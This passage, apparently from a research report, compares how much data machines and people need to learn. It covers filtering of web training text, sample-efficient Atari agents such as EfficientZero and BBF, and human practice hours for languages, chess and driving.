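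Part of that gain comes from choosing training text to suit the test. Models trained on text chosen for particular tests did best on those tests but lost some broader ability. When the researchers instead selected pages using 39 other tests, the models still matched or beat the baselines on the original tests. So the filter does select some generally useful text, but gains on the tests it targets overstate the general benefit.

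The best filter also depends on the amount of computation used for training. The researchers found that keeping the top 3 per cent worked best at 10²⁰ operations, and estimated that the best share would rise to 30 per cent at 10²³. With little computation, a network can be trained on only a little text, so it helps to select that text carefully. With more computation, a strict filter leaves too little variety.

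In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested an extreme case of this. They drew 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and applied five filters to the sample. They then trained networks of various sizes for many passes over each version, adjusting the weight decay, and compared the lowest loss reached on each version, regardless of compute.

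| Version | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 670 million |
| Pages with common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Pages without heavy repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English pages | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb, a combination of such filters | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 million |

For networks of at least 330 million parameters, training on the unfiltered text eventually gave the lowest loss, even though the losses were measured on cleaner English text, including educational pages, and the English filter would have discarded almost three quarters of the pool. With 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text still gave a higher loss than most of the filtered versions after 100 billion tokens of training, and seemed unlikely to overtake them.

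Mohri and colleagues found that even text with its words in random order can help larger networks. They added new web pages, shuffled in this way, to the original pool. For a network of 330 million parameters, all but the largest addition eventually lowered the loss below that of the original pool. The shuffled pages still show which words tend to occur together, and a larger network seems better able to use this information without being misled by the word order. The value of a text therefore depends partly on the network trained on it, so the contributions of data and methods may not stay separate at larger scales.

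For now, filtering makes sense for the largest models. Mohri and colleagues tested pools of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated to a Common Crawl pool of 240 trillion. They estimate that training on the whole pool, unfiltered, could become the best choice at around 10³⁰ operations. That is over 300 times more than the roughly 3 × 10²⁷ operations needed to train a network of 5 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens.

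### Counting the text that a filter discards

A better filter counts as a gain in data efficiency if D means the text a model trains on, but often not if D means the text its developer had to collect. Take the filter that made training 4.7 times as compute-efficient while keeping a tenth of the text. If that saving splits evenly between network size and text, the model needs 2.2 times fewer training tokens. Suppose it needed 100 billion tokens without the filter:

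| | Without the filter | With the filter | D′/D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens trained on | 100 billion | 46 billion | 2.2 |
| Tokens collected | 100 billion | 460 billion | 0.22 |

The developer trains on less than half as much text but has to collect 4.6 times as much raw text. A filter that keeps a tenth of the text saves raw text only if it cuts the training tokens more than tenfold. The results of Mohri and colleagues suggest that these filters waste data when raw text is fixed and compute is plentiful.

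For filtered text, as for generated text, the number of tokens trained on is the better count to compare with estimates of human learning. But a gain from filtering should be credited to the selection of the text rather than to the learner.

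## Learning Atari games from two hours of play

A program that learns a video game by playing it produces its own data, so better data filtering can't explain an improvement in its scores. People can learn the same game from a similar amount of practice. Atari games have therefore become one of the most direct tests of how much machines and people learn from the same experience.

### The test and its score

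The standard test is Atari 100k. A learning program, or agent, plays each of 26 games for 100,000 actions. Each action lasts four frames, so the agent sees 400,000 frames per game, or 111 minutes of play at 60 frames a second. According to *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023), a professional games tester had about the same amount of practice before DeepMind recorded the human scores used for comparison.

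A point is worth far more in some games than in others, so researchers rescale the results:

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play gets a normalized score of 0, and matching the tester gets 1. In Pong, random play scores −20.7 and the tester scored 14.6, so an agent that scores 16.7 gets (16.7 + 20.7)/(14.6 + 20.7), or 1.06. The reference scores never change, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the same ones DeepMind published with its first Atari agents.

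The tester played competently but not at a champion's level. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that some agents trained without a limit on practice average more than 100 times the tester's score but still fall well short of human world records.

The score shows how well an agent plays after a fixed amount of practice, so it isn't itself a ratio of data.

### From 200 million frames to 400,000

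DeepMind's DQN played 200 million frames of each game, about 926 hours. Its mean human-normalised score was 2.20 and its median was 0.96. Early agents limited to two hours did much worse. SimPLe, from the team that proposed the 100k test, had a median of 0.14.

An agent called EfficientZero reached a mean of 1.94 and a median of 1.09 with 400,000 frames. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, describe this as close to DQN's performance with 500 times less data. DQN dates from 2015, so data efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.8 a year over six years. This rate comes from frame counts, with no conversion from compute. But DQN is a weak baseline because its designers weren't trying to save data. Kielak and others had already shown that Rainbow, a successor to DQN, could match SimPLe when properly tuned.

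In 2023, Schwarzer and colleagues introduced BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"). They estimate that after two hours of play it performs about as well as DQN does after 256 hours, and in another comparison they estimate a 500-fold reduction in play. BBF's average over the middle half of its results also reached the tester's level with a fifth of the play that its immediate predecessor needed.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest scores, a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, for the agent of the same name. However, the scores it lists for each game give a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23. The same calculation reproduces the published averages for EfficientZero and BBF, so the mistake is probably in the paper's summary figures or its listed scores. Either way, the agent scores higher than the tester on average.

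### How agents learn more from each action

EfficientZero learns a model of the game. One network compresses the screen into a list of numbers, called the state, and another predicts the next state and the reward after a given action. In MuZero, the agent EfficientZero is based on, this model learned only from rewards and estimates of future success. Those are a few numbers per action, and in many games the reward is usually zero. EfficientZero also compares each predicted state with the state computed from the real next screen. A state contains at least a few hundred numbers, so every action gives the model much more to learn from.

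The agent plans by trying out sequences of actions inside this model before it acts. For each sequence, it adds up the predicted rewards and estimates how good the final position is. It concentrates this search on the more promising sequences. It then uses the result to choose its next action and to train the network that proposes actions.

Prediction errors build up as the agent looks further ahead. In Pong, it's easy to predict that a paddle that stays still will miss the ball, but hard to predict the exact frame on which the point will be lost. EfficientZero therefore predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each step.

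Agents also store their past play and train on it many times. But old play came from a weaker version of the agent, so the rewards that followed a position partly reflect mistakes the agent no longer makes. EfficientZero V2 revalues old positions by simulating how its current version would continue from them. This works badly when its model of the game is poor, so the agent relies on real rewards early in training and for its most recent play.

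BBF reaches a similar level without planning ahead. It estimates the value of each possible action directly and adjusts its parameters eight times per action, while DQN adjusts them once every four actions. Adjusting a network this often on so little play makes it overfit to its earliest experience. To prevent this, BBF partly resets the network after every 40,000 adjustments, or 5,000 actions. It gives the last layers new random values and moves the earlier layers halfway towards random values. It keeps its stored play, so the network can quickly relearn from it. BBF's predecessor moved the earlier layers only 20 per cent of the way, which worked less well.

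Resets and weight decay let BBF benefit from a larger network. BBF's network has 15 layers, each four times the usual width, whereas DQN used three layers to process the image. When Schwarzer and colleagues simply enlarged the original network of BBF's predecessor, its performance collapsed. Larger language models also need less data, but when text is scarce, this holds only if the training method changes too.

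BBF and EfficientZero differ in most ways, but both train the network to predict its own internal representation of future game states. Removing this prediction task from BBF made it substantially worse. Predicting what comes next gives an agent something to learn from even when it earns no points.

### Large wins and large losses

These averages hide enormous differences between games. Here are three of EfficientZero V2's results:

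| Game | Random | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.83 |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 99.8 | 0.001 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 1,974.0 | 0.045 |

The agent has learned almost nothing in Private Eye and very little in Seaquest. The median of its three scores is 0.045, but the mean is 4.63, which makes the agent look far better than the tester.

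Breakout counts for so much partly because the tester played it badly, scoring only 30.5 points. If the tester had scored 60, the agent's normalised score would fall from 13.8 to 6.8, and its mean over all 26 games would drop by 0.27. Five games (Breakout, Demon Attack, Asterix, Krull and Boxing) account for two thirds of EfficientZero V2's total normalised score.

The median has a different weakness, because an agent could score zero in 12 of the 26 games without changing it. Many researchers now prefer the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. They often add the optimality gap, the average amount by which an agent falls short of 1, with scores above 1 counted as 1. *From Observations to Events* (2026), which tests agents that learn models of their games, uses all four measures.

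The next table shows these measures for the scores listed by Wang and colleagues. The interquartile means and optimality gaps are approximate because researchers normally calculate them from individual runs, and the list gives only each agent's average score in each game.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Optimality gap (lower is better) | Games above the human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
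| EfficientZero | 1.94 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.37 | 14 |
| BBF | 2.25 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 0.31 | 12 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2.68 | 1.23 | 1.26 | 0.34 | 15 |

EfficientZero V2 leads on every measure except the optimality gap, where BBF does better because it falls short of the human tester by smaller margins. In Freeway, for example, BBF scores 25.5, close to the tester's 29.6, while EfficientZero V2 scores zero. No agent here matches the tester in every game, so none is human-level by that standard.

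The LessWrong post on the data-efficiency gap counts nine games in which the tester beats every agent that Wang and colleagues list. Most of these games require a long series of correct actions before any reward, or systematic exploration of a large maze. The agents' comfortable wins are mostly in games that require quick reactions and give frequent rewards. The averages therefore depend on how many games of each kind the test includes.

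Researchers might also have tuned their agents to these 26 games. Schwarzer and colleagues checked this by running BBF on 29 other Atari games. Both BBF and DQN did worse on these than on the original 26, but BBF's advantage over DQN was about the same. So the extra games seem to be harder for any agent, and there is no sign that BBF works only on the games used to develop it.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

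No later agent seems to have clearly outperformed EfficientZero V2. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) presents a new agent but still names EfficientZero V2 as the best on this test. The agent in *NASDAQ* (2026) scores 17 in Breakout and 1,320 in Asterix, compared with 400 and 61,810 for EfficientZero V2.

Copying scores from one paper to another can also mislead. Wang and colleagues list a Battle Zone score of 12,250 for an agent called DreamerV3, but *NASDAQ* lists 20,300. A difference that large could make a new method look better or worse than it is.

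Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, asked whether BBF could benefit from still more parameters. They compared three versions, all with two adjustments per action to save compute:

| Version | Parameters | Interquartile mean | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| BBF with one much wider network | 210 million | 0.72 | 14 |
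| Five BBF networks averaged | 195 million | 0.96 | 8 |

Making the single network five times wider hurt performance, while averaging the value estimates of five separate networks improved it. Ensembles of language models trained on scarce text show the same pattern. The gain is modest, though, as the ensemble beat ordinary BBF in only 15 of the 26 games, with five runs per game. BBF also already scores above 1 with eight adjustments per action, higher than the ensemble's 0.96. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect their ensemble to improve with more adjustments too, but they lacked the compute to test this.

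### How quickly people learn

People can reach the tester's level in some of these games in much less than two hours. In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited people online and had each play one of four games that was new to them. They told the players only which keys to use and left them to work out the rest. Within a minute the players were doing better than random play. Within 15 minutes they reached the tester's level in Frostbite, Venture and Stargunner and were getting close in Amidar.

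The researchers compared people with an improved version of DQN. In every game, people took a few minutes to pass the score it had reached after 115 hours. In Frostbite and Venture, they also passed the score it had reached after 920 hours.

The comparison makes people look somewhat better than they are. Each point on the human learning curves is the best score a player had achieved so far, while the tester's score is an average over about 20 attempts. A player with one lucky attempt can therefore seem to match the tester without playing as well on average. Tsividis and colleagues also chose two of the games because people were known to beat the network at them, though they chose the other two because people lost to it.

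Frostbite and Amidar are both in Atari 100k, so newer agents can be compared with these players. After 111 minutes of Frostbite, BBF has a human-normalised score of 0.54 and EfficientZero V2 has 0.25, both well short of the tester. If people really match the tester within 15 minutes, they do better than these agents with less than a seventh of the practice. In Amidar the agents are even further behind, with 0.14 for BBF and 0.10 for EfficientZero V2.

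### What people already know

A person starts an unfamiliar game with years of experience of seeing and handling things, while these agents start with none. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much that experience helps. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and takes a key to a door. They then made versions that looked or responded differently but kept the same route to the door. A different group of 120 people played each version.

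| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders require an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Background patterns hide which surfaces hold the player | 4.7 minutes |
| Objects have misleading appearances, such as a ladder that looks like fire | 6.1 minutes |
| Background patterns again, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes |
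| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
| All of these visual cues are missing | about 20 minutes |

Without the visual cues, people took 11 times as long and moved around almost at random. The true slowdown may be larger, because many players gave up and the researchers stopped everyone after 30 minutes. People still knew that things fall down and that the left arrow key moves a character left. When Dubey and colleagues also changed gravity and scrambled the keys, they struggled to finish the game themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

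The researchers also gave a learning agent a smaller game and several disguised versions of it. Most of the disguises made no significant difference, but the agent needed nearly twice as many actions when similar objects no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network is built to treat similar patterns the same way. So the agent also had some useful assumptions built in, though far fewer than a person has.

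In a related small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. The agent needed about 4 million either way, so unfamiliar graphics reduced the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. If people slowed down 11-fold, as they did in the larger game without any cues, the advantage would still be about 120-fold. This is a rough guess, because it combines results from two games and the agent dates from 2018, but it suggests that familiar graphics explain only part of the gap.

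Tsividis and colleagues found that recognizing the birds and fish in Frostbite hardly affects how well people first play. They blurred these objects so that players could see that something was there but not what it was. First attempts averaged 417 points with the blur and 356 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about real birds doesn't help much because the birds in Frostbite behave differently and can push a person around. Reading the instruction manual raised the average first score to 1,848, and watching someone else play for a minute and a half raised it to 1,144.

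The two studies fit together fairly well. The blurred objects in Frostbite still stood out from the background, and in the other study, the single change that slowed players most was hiding where the objects were. Knowing that the world consists of separate objects worth investigating seems to matter more than knowing what each object is. Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game made by Dubey and colleagues, people walked straight to a princess and ended the game, missing hidden rewards along the way. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

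### Does imagined play count as experience?

EfficientZero's two hours include only the time it spends in the real game. It also plays in its learned model and goes over old play repeatedly. In the comments on the LessWrong post, Byrnes objects to leaving this out of a comparison with people. He gives the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, which trained on 40 million games against itself. If a later version needed only 100 real games and played the rest in a learned model, Byrnes says he would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns.

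He adds that imagined practice takes up a person's time. Someone replaying a chess game in their head pays little attention to the world, so the imagined game replaces other experience instead of adding to it.

The case for leaving imagined play out of the count is that only real experience is scarce. A robot can break while it practises and a medical trial takes years, but a computer can run a learned model as often as its owner can afford. The LessWrong post describes this as the natural way to learn from a small number of real attempts. Byrnes accepts that it helps when compute is plentiful and data are limited, but he objects to using it as evidence that machines learn like people.

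The choice greatly affects the measured progress. DQN took 50 million actions in each game and made one adjustment every four actions, or 12.5 million adjustments. BBF makes 800,000. If BBF matches DQN with 500 times less play, it uses only about 16 times fewer adjustments. The remaining factor of 32 comes from making more adjustments per action.

Under the counting rule for generated text, imagined play adds to compute but not to D. Byrnes's count is more useful for judging whether an agent learns the way a person does. A person who masters Frostbite in 15 minutes of continuous play has almost no time to rehearse, so on his count the gap with people is wider than it appears from the Atari 100k scores.

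D counts only real play, but this includes recorded human play as well as the agent's own. The agent Dreamer 4 learned a model of Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play. It then practised entirely inside that model and learned to find diamonds without ever playing the real game. The 2,500 hours of recordings therefore count towards D.

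## Measuring how much practice adults need

Researchers can directly time people learning an Atari game. But most adult skills take months or years to learn, and many of the estimates of practice time that people quote are anecdotal. Better estimates exist for languages, because governments run full-time courses, and for chess, because ratings show when a player reached a given level. Even these estimates depend on who the learners were and which hours were counted.

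### Class hours for a foreign language

The US Foreign Service Institute has taught languages to American diplomats since 1947. It publishes the average time its students need to reach level 3, "Professional Working Proficiency", on a government scale from 0 to 5. Level 3 is a demanding target. The Council of American Ambassadors' *American Diplomacy and the Foreign Language Challenge* puts the average language major at an American university at 1+ or 2.

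The first column of hours below comes from a January 2021 archived copy of the institute's page. The second comes from *FSI finally updates their website to hopefully stop being misquoted*, a language-learning forum post that quotes the January 2025 version.

| Languages | Weeks | Class hours, 2021 | Class hours, 2025 | Class and self-study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, French, Dutch and others close to English | 24–30 | 600–750 | 552–690 | 960–1,200 |
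| German, Indonesian, Swahili | 36 | 900 | 828 | 1,440 |
| Russian, Hindi, Thai and many others | 44 | 1,100 | 1,012 | 1,760 |
| Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 88 | 2,200 | 2,200 | 3,520 |

Most of the 2025 figures are 8 per cent lower because the institute now counts 23 class hours a week instead of 25. The courses take as many weeks as before, so diplomats aren't learning faster. The figure for the hardest languages is still 2,200 hours, although 88 weeks at 23 hours a week would come to 2,024. Either the institute didn't update that figure, or those languages get more class time each week.

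The last column adds homework. The newer page gives a typical week as 23 hours in class and 17 hours of self-study, so the totals are 40 hours multiplied by the number of weeks. People who quote only the class hours leave out about 40 per cent of the work. The totals may still be too low. The forum post mentions a student who passed the Spanish exams after 24 weeks and estimated the total at 1,300 hours, compared with 960 in the table.

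Neither column includes what students hear outside their studies. According to ADST's 2016 history of the programme, *Teaching the Foreign Service to Speak Foreign Languages*, the second 44 weeks of the hardest courses take place at schools abroad. A student of Chinese who spends that time in Taiwan hears the language in shops and on television as well as in class.

The Mandarin course at the US military's language school in California provides a rough check. *Student becomes the teacher* (Goodfellow Air Force Base, 2022) gives its average length as 64 weeks, or 2,240 hours. That is close to the diplomats' 2,200 hours, although the two schools may not teach to the same level. The military figure also leaves out homework, since the Department of War describes six to seven hours of class a day, and seven hours a day, five days a week, for 64 weeks is exactly 2,240 hours.

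### Who the students are

Frederick Jackson and Marsha Kaplan, who worked at the institute, describe its students in a draft talk posted by the Interagency Language Roundtable. On average, the students were about 40 years old and already knew 2.3 languages besides English. They were highly motivated because their jobs depended on the result. Native speakers taught them in classes of at most six. A person learning alone in the evenings would probably need more hours.

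It is less clear how much the students are selected for talent. Jackson and Kaplan say that the foreign service doesn't necessarily choose people for language aptitude. However, the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (2004) describes an aptitude test that helps offices pick candidates for language training, with higher recommended scores for harder languages. Even if the selection is mild, the students had already won places in a competitive profession.

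Jackson and Kaplan report that about three quarters of full-time students reached or exceeded their goal. The published hours match the length of the courses, so they roughly reflect the time in which most students succeed. The median student may be ready somewhat earlier, and the slowest quarter needs longer. The institute has tried and failed to shorten its courses, which suggests that the hours aren't simply padding.

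Differences in how long languages take to learn show how much earlier knowledge helps. An English speaker needs about 600 class hours for Spanish and 2,200 for Japanese, so knowing English (and the culture that comes with it) saves about 1,600 more hours for Spanish than for Japanese. This saving resembles the effective data that a network gains from pretraining when it learns a new task. However, we can measure only the difference in savings between the two languages, because nobody can find out how long an adult with no language would take to learn Spanish.

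### From hours to words

At 150 words a minute, a speaker produces 9,000 words an hour. If someone spoke the new language without a pause through every class, the student would hear

- 600 hours × 9,000 = 5.4 million words of Spanish
- 2,200 hours × 9,000 = 19.8 million words of Japanese.

The second figure is roughly 26 million tokens, at three quarters of an English word per token. That is about an eighth of Patel's figure of 200 million tokens for a person by adulthood.

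These figures are upper bounds for speech in class, because class time also includes silences, explanations in English and students' own halting sentences. If fluent speech filled half the time, the Japanese figure would fall to about 10 million words. Much of that would be sentences repeated in drills, so the amount of unique text could be far smaller.

A student could hear and read more than the 20 million words estimated for class. Self-study adds 1,320 hours to the 2,200 hours of class. At 250 words a minute, a fluent reader would cover 19.8 million words in those 1,320 hours, though a beginner reads much more slowly. Two hours a day of conversation and television during 44 weeks abroad would add 5.5 million. A range of 10 million to 45 million words therefore covers most reasonable assumptions for the hardest languages. The top of that range is more than four times the bottom, but using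 the range is better than treating the class figure as exact.

Converting hours of lessons to a word count also leaves out everything except the words. A teacher points at objects, corrects mistakes and changes the lesson when a student is confused, and the student asks questions. A million words heard this way may teach much more than a million words of recorded speech.

### Hours to become a chess master

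The best-known theory of expert skill comes from Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*. They studied violinists and pianists and concluded that differences in skill, even among elite performers, are closely related to the amount of deliberate practice, which they define as activities designed to improve performance. Such practice usually takes effort and isn't much fun, and people can keep it up for only a few hours a day.

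Chess is a good place to test the theory because players have a numerical rating that rises when they win and falls when they lose. A rating of 2200 makes someone a master. In *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, Gobet and Campitelli (2007) gave a questionnaire to 104 Argentinian players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters. The players estimated how many hours a week they had spent on chess in each year of their lives, alone and with others. The researchers multiplied each weekly figure by 52, and could tell from old rating lists when 34 of the players had reached 2200.

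| Hours before reaching 2200 | Fastest | Average | Slowest | Slowest/fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying alone | 728 | 4,325 | 16,120 | 22 |
| With others, including tournaments | 1,612 | 6,727 | 14,196 | 9 |
| Total | 3,016 | 11,053 | 23,608 | 8 |

The average is close to the popular figure of 10,000 hours, but the slowest master needed almost eight times as much practice as the fastest. Some of this spread must come from poor memory, since players were estimating their weekly hours from many years earlier, but memory probably doesn't explain all of it.

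The average also leaves out players who haven't become masters. Some had practised for more than 25,000 hours, longer than the slowest master, and were still rated below 2200. Suppose five people take up chess seriously. Three become masters after 3,000, 8,000 and 14,000 hours, and two are still trying after 25,000. The average for the three masters is about 8,300 hours and their median is 8,000, but the median for all five people is 14,000, whether or not the other two ever succeed.

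Gobet and Campitelli also fitted a formula to the ratings of the whole group:

rating = 946 + 243 × log₁₀(hours with others) + 168 if the player ever had a coach

Every tenfold increase in practice adds 243 points, so doubling it adds about 73. The formula is unreliable for estimating how many hours it takes to reach 2200, because it gives far more than the 6,727 hours that the actual masters had averaged. For a coached player, the logarithm must be (2200 − 946 − 168)/243 = 4.47, which means about 29,000 hours. Without a coach, the answer is 145,000 hours, or 20 hours a week for 139 years.

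The two calculations cover different groups of players. The formula predicts the average rating of all players with a given amount of practice, and most of them never reach 2200. The 6,727-hour figure comes from players who did, and they may have learned unusually quickly. The formula also explains only 36 per cent of the variation in ratings, and both answers lie at the edge of the data or far beyond it. An hours figure taken from successful learners is reasonable for estimating what people can do, but it is a poor guide to how much practice a typical person would need.

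These hours also include practice in childhood. On average, the international masters in the sample had started playing seriously at about 10, and the players without an international rating at almost 19. About one in four players who became serious by the age of 12 reached the level of international master or grandmaster, compared with one in 55 of those who started later. Starting age still predicted rating after Gobet and Campitelli adjusted for total practice. An adult beginner might therefore need more than 11,000 hours to become a master, or might never become one.

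### How much of the difference practice explains

The chess results fit a wider pattern. In *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions*, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) pooled 157 results covering more than 11,000 people and calculated how much of the variance in performance (a measure of how widely people differ) was associated with deliberate practice. The first column below gives their figures as first published, and the other two follow from it.

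| Field | Variance explained | Correlation | Reduction in typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 0.51 | 14% |
| Music | 21% | 0.46 | 11% |
| Sports | 18% | 0.42 | 9% |
| Education | 4% | 0.20 | 2% |
| Professions | under 1% | under 0.10 | under 1% |

The last column shows how little hours of practice help predict an individual's skill. Knowing how much each chess player has practised makes the errors in guessing their level only about 14 per cent smaller than knowing nothing about them.

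The violin result was also weaker when the 1993 study was repeated. Practice explained 26 per cent of the variance between violinists, compared with 48 per cent in the original, according to Inside the Arts' *Revisiting Deliberate Practice* (2019).

Part of the unexplained variance is measurement error. People misremember their practice, and a single test or season is an imperfect measure of skill. If each measure had a reliability of 0.8 (on a scale where 1 means no random error), the 26 per cent for games would rise to 0.26/(0.8 × 0.8), or 41 per cent. Macnamara (2016), in *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports*, finds that practice accounts for less than half of the variance under a wide range of such assumptions.

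Ericsson (2016) objected to the sports analysis's choice of studies. He noted that it omitted two estimates for training led by a coach, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.92, which would mean that practice explained 76 and 85 per cent of the variance. He also argued that 9 of the 52 results in the analysis weren't pure measures of practice. His broader point is reasonable, because an hour with a good coach and an hour of casual play shouldn't count equally.

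But the two excluded estimates are weak evidence for such a large effect. The statistics Ericsson gives for the first imply a sample of only about 30 athletes. That estimate also compares international with national athletes, which ignores differences in ability within each group. The evidence from chess also only partly supports his distinction. Players who had had a coach tended to have higher ratings, but practice with others predicted ratings at least as well as solitary study did, even though other chess researchers had proposed solitary study as the better measure of deliberate practice.

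None of these percentages measures how much practice a skill requires. If every surgeon in a study has trained for 15,000 hours, practice explains none of the differences in their skill, even though none of them could operate without it. This could partly explain the very low figure for professions. The critics have shown that people differ greatly in how much they gain from practice, which is a reason to report a range of hours, but they haven't shown that an average person could become an expert quickly.

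### Learning to drive

Official figures for learning to drive are higher than the 20 or so hours that commentators on AI often give for a teenager, and higher than the 30 hours used in the LessWrong post on data efficiency. Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency has long said that people who pass the test have had an average of about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice, or 67 hours in total. California requires learners under 18 to complete 50 hours of supervised practice, including 10 at night.

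The popular figure is possible for a quick learner but isn't typical. Even the 67-hour figure covers only people who pass, and slightly under half of British practical driving tests end in a pass.

People are still learning to drive safely after they pass the test. New drivers crash most often in their first months alone on the road, and their crash rate falls steeply as they gain experience. Older beginners improve too, so growing up explains only part of the fall. If it took three years of driving for an hour a day to approach an experienced driver's safety, the total, including practice before the test, would be over 1,100 hours. A comparison with self-driving cars should use that total if the standard is safe driving, or just the hours before the test if the standard is passing it.

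### Choosing which hours to report

Any figure for human practice depends on at least four choices, and the table shows how much each can change it. The first row uses Simon and Chase's old estimate of the time that strong club players and masters spend on chess, as cited by Gobet and Campitelli.

| Choice | Smaller figure | Larger figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence or mastery | Strong club player: 1,000–5,000 hours | Master: 10,000–50,000 hours | 10 |
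| Fastest or average learner | Fastest chess master: 3,016 hours | Average chess master: 11,053 hours | 3.7 |
| Lessons alone or all study | Spanish, class only: 552 hours | Spanish, with homework: 960 hours | 1.7 |
| Which earlier skills count | Spanish for an English speaker: 960 hours | Japanese for an English speaker: 3,520 hours | 3.7 |

The choices of whose practice to count and which kinds to include can together change the estimate by a factor of 32. The fastest chess master took 728 hours, counting only solitary study, and the slowest took 23,608 hours, counting all practice. Both are true answers to how long it takes to become a master, so someone can choose the figure that makes people look quick or slow.

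Rest is harder to count. A student who takes 88 weeks to learn Japanese is awake for about 9,900 hours in that time and studies for 3,520 of them. The brain may keep sorting and rehearsing the material during the other waking hours and sleep. Like an agent's imagined play, this would add to the computation used in learning but not to the data.

For a typical person, the most useful figure is the median number of hours, including homework, needed to reach the standard of a published test, calculated over everyone who started, dropouts included. None of the sources on languages, chess or driving gives exactly that. The language courses come closest because they have a fixed test and a known success rate. Their range of 960 to 3,520 hours is a better starting point than the chess average, as long as anyone who uses it also mentions that the students were educated adults, most of whom already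 knew other languages.

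## Putting people and machines on one scale

By most estimates, machines need between 10,000 and a million times as much data as people. The estimates differ partly because they compare different things: all the language a person and a model take in, the practice each needs to learn one new skill, what each learns from the same amount of text, or the data each needs to reach the same score. These comparisons give very different ratios, and on some narrow tasks the machine needs less data than the person.

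### All the language in a lifetime

The best-known ratios divide a model's training text by the language a person has heard and read. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person encounters 200 million tokens by adulthood, assuming 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to 210 million words, or closer to 280 million tokens. He compares his estimate with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens used for the largest models and calls the difference close to a millionfold.

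The startup Flapping Airplanes estimates that people are 100,000 to 1 million times as data-efficient as current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. The company has raised $180 million to build models that learn from much less data, so it has an interest in the gap being large. Another startup, Core Automation, wants models that need 100 times less data. If Flapping Airplanes' estimate is right, people would still be 1,000 to 10,000 times as data-efficient as those models.

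Both numbers in the division are uncertain. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that a child in a talkative environment hears about a million words a month, and a child who hears little language about 100,000. By age 20, keen readers may have taken in 400 million words, and someone who heard little and didn't read only 30 million. For machines, the LessWrong post on data efficiency lists published training sets of about 15 trillion to 40 trillion tokens. The table converts tokens to words and adds 200 trillion tokens as a high reading of Patel's range.

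| Words a person takes in | Model with 15 trillion tokens | Model with 40 trillion tokens | Model with 200 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 380,000 | 1 million | 5 million |
| 200 million | 56,000 | 150,000 | 750,000 |
| 400 million | 28,000 | 75,000 | 380,000 |

The largest ratio is almost 180 times the smallest, although every entry uses the same procedure.

A more serious problem is that lifetime totals don't hold performance fixed. The organizers of BabyLM, a yearly contest for models trained on little text, calculate that Chinchilla saw over 10,000 words for each word a 13-year-old has heard. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens has a ratio almost 30 times as large because its developers gave it more text. It knows more as a result, so the larger ratio doesn't make it a worse learner.

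Large models also know far more than any one person. Suppose that 1,000 specialists have each taken in 150 million words of everyday language, mostly shared, and 50 million words about their own field. Together they have learned from about 50 billion words, counting the shared language once. If a model trained on 40 trillion tokens knew everything they know, the ratio of its training words to theirs would be about 600, compared with 150,000 for a single specialist. This example is invented, and nobody has measured how many specialists it would take to match a model's knowledge, but it shows how much of the ratio could come from breadth.

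Sensory input and inherited structure change the count too. Patel thinks including the senses would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens would have used 400 times as much data as a person. According to a calculation in the LessWrong post, a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as such a model's text contains, which would put that ratio below 1. Patel replies that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent, so most of that input can't be essential.

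Inheritance is harder to convert into tokens. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can store 6 billion bits. At the post's rough figure of 4 bits per token, that equals 1.5 billion tokens. Adding these to a person's 280 million tokens cuts the ratio from about 140,000 to 22,000. The conversion assumes that a bit of genome is no more useful than a bit of text, but evolution may have made it much more useful.

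### One new skill

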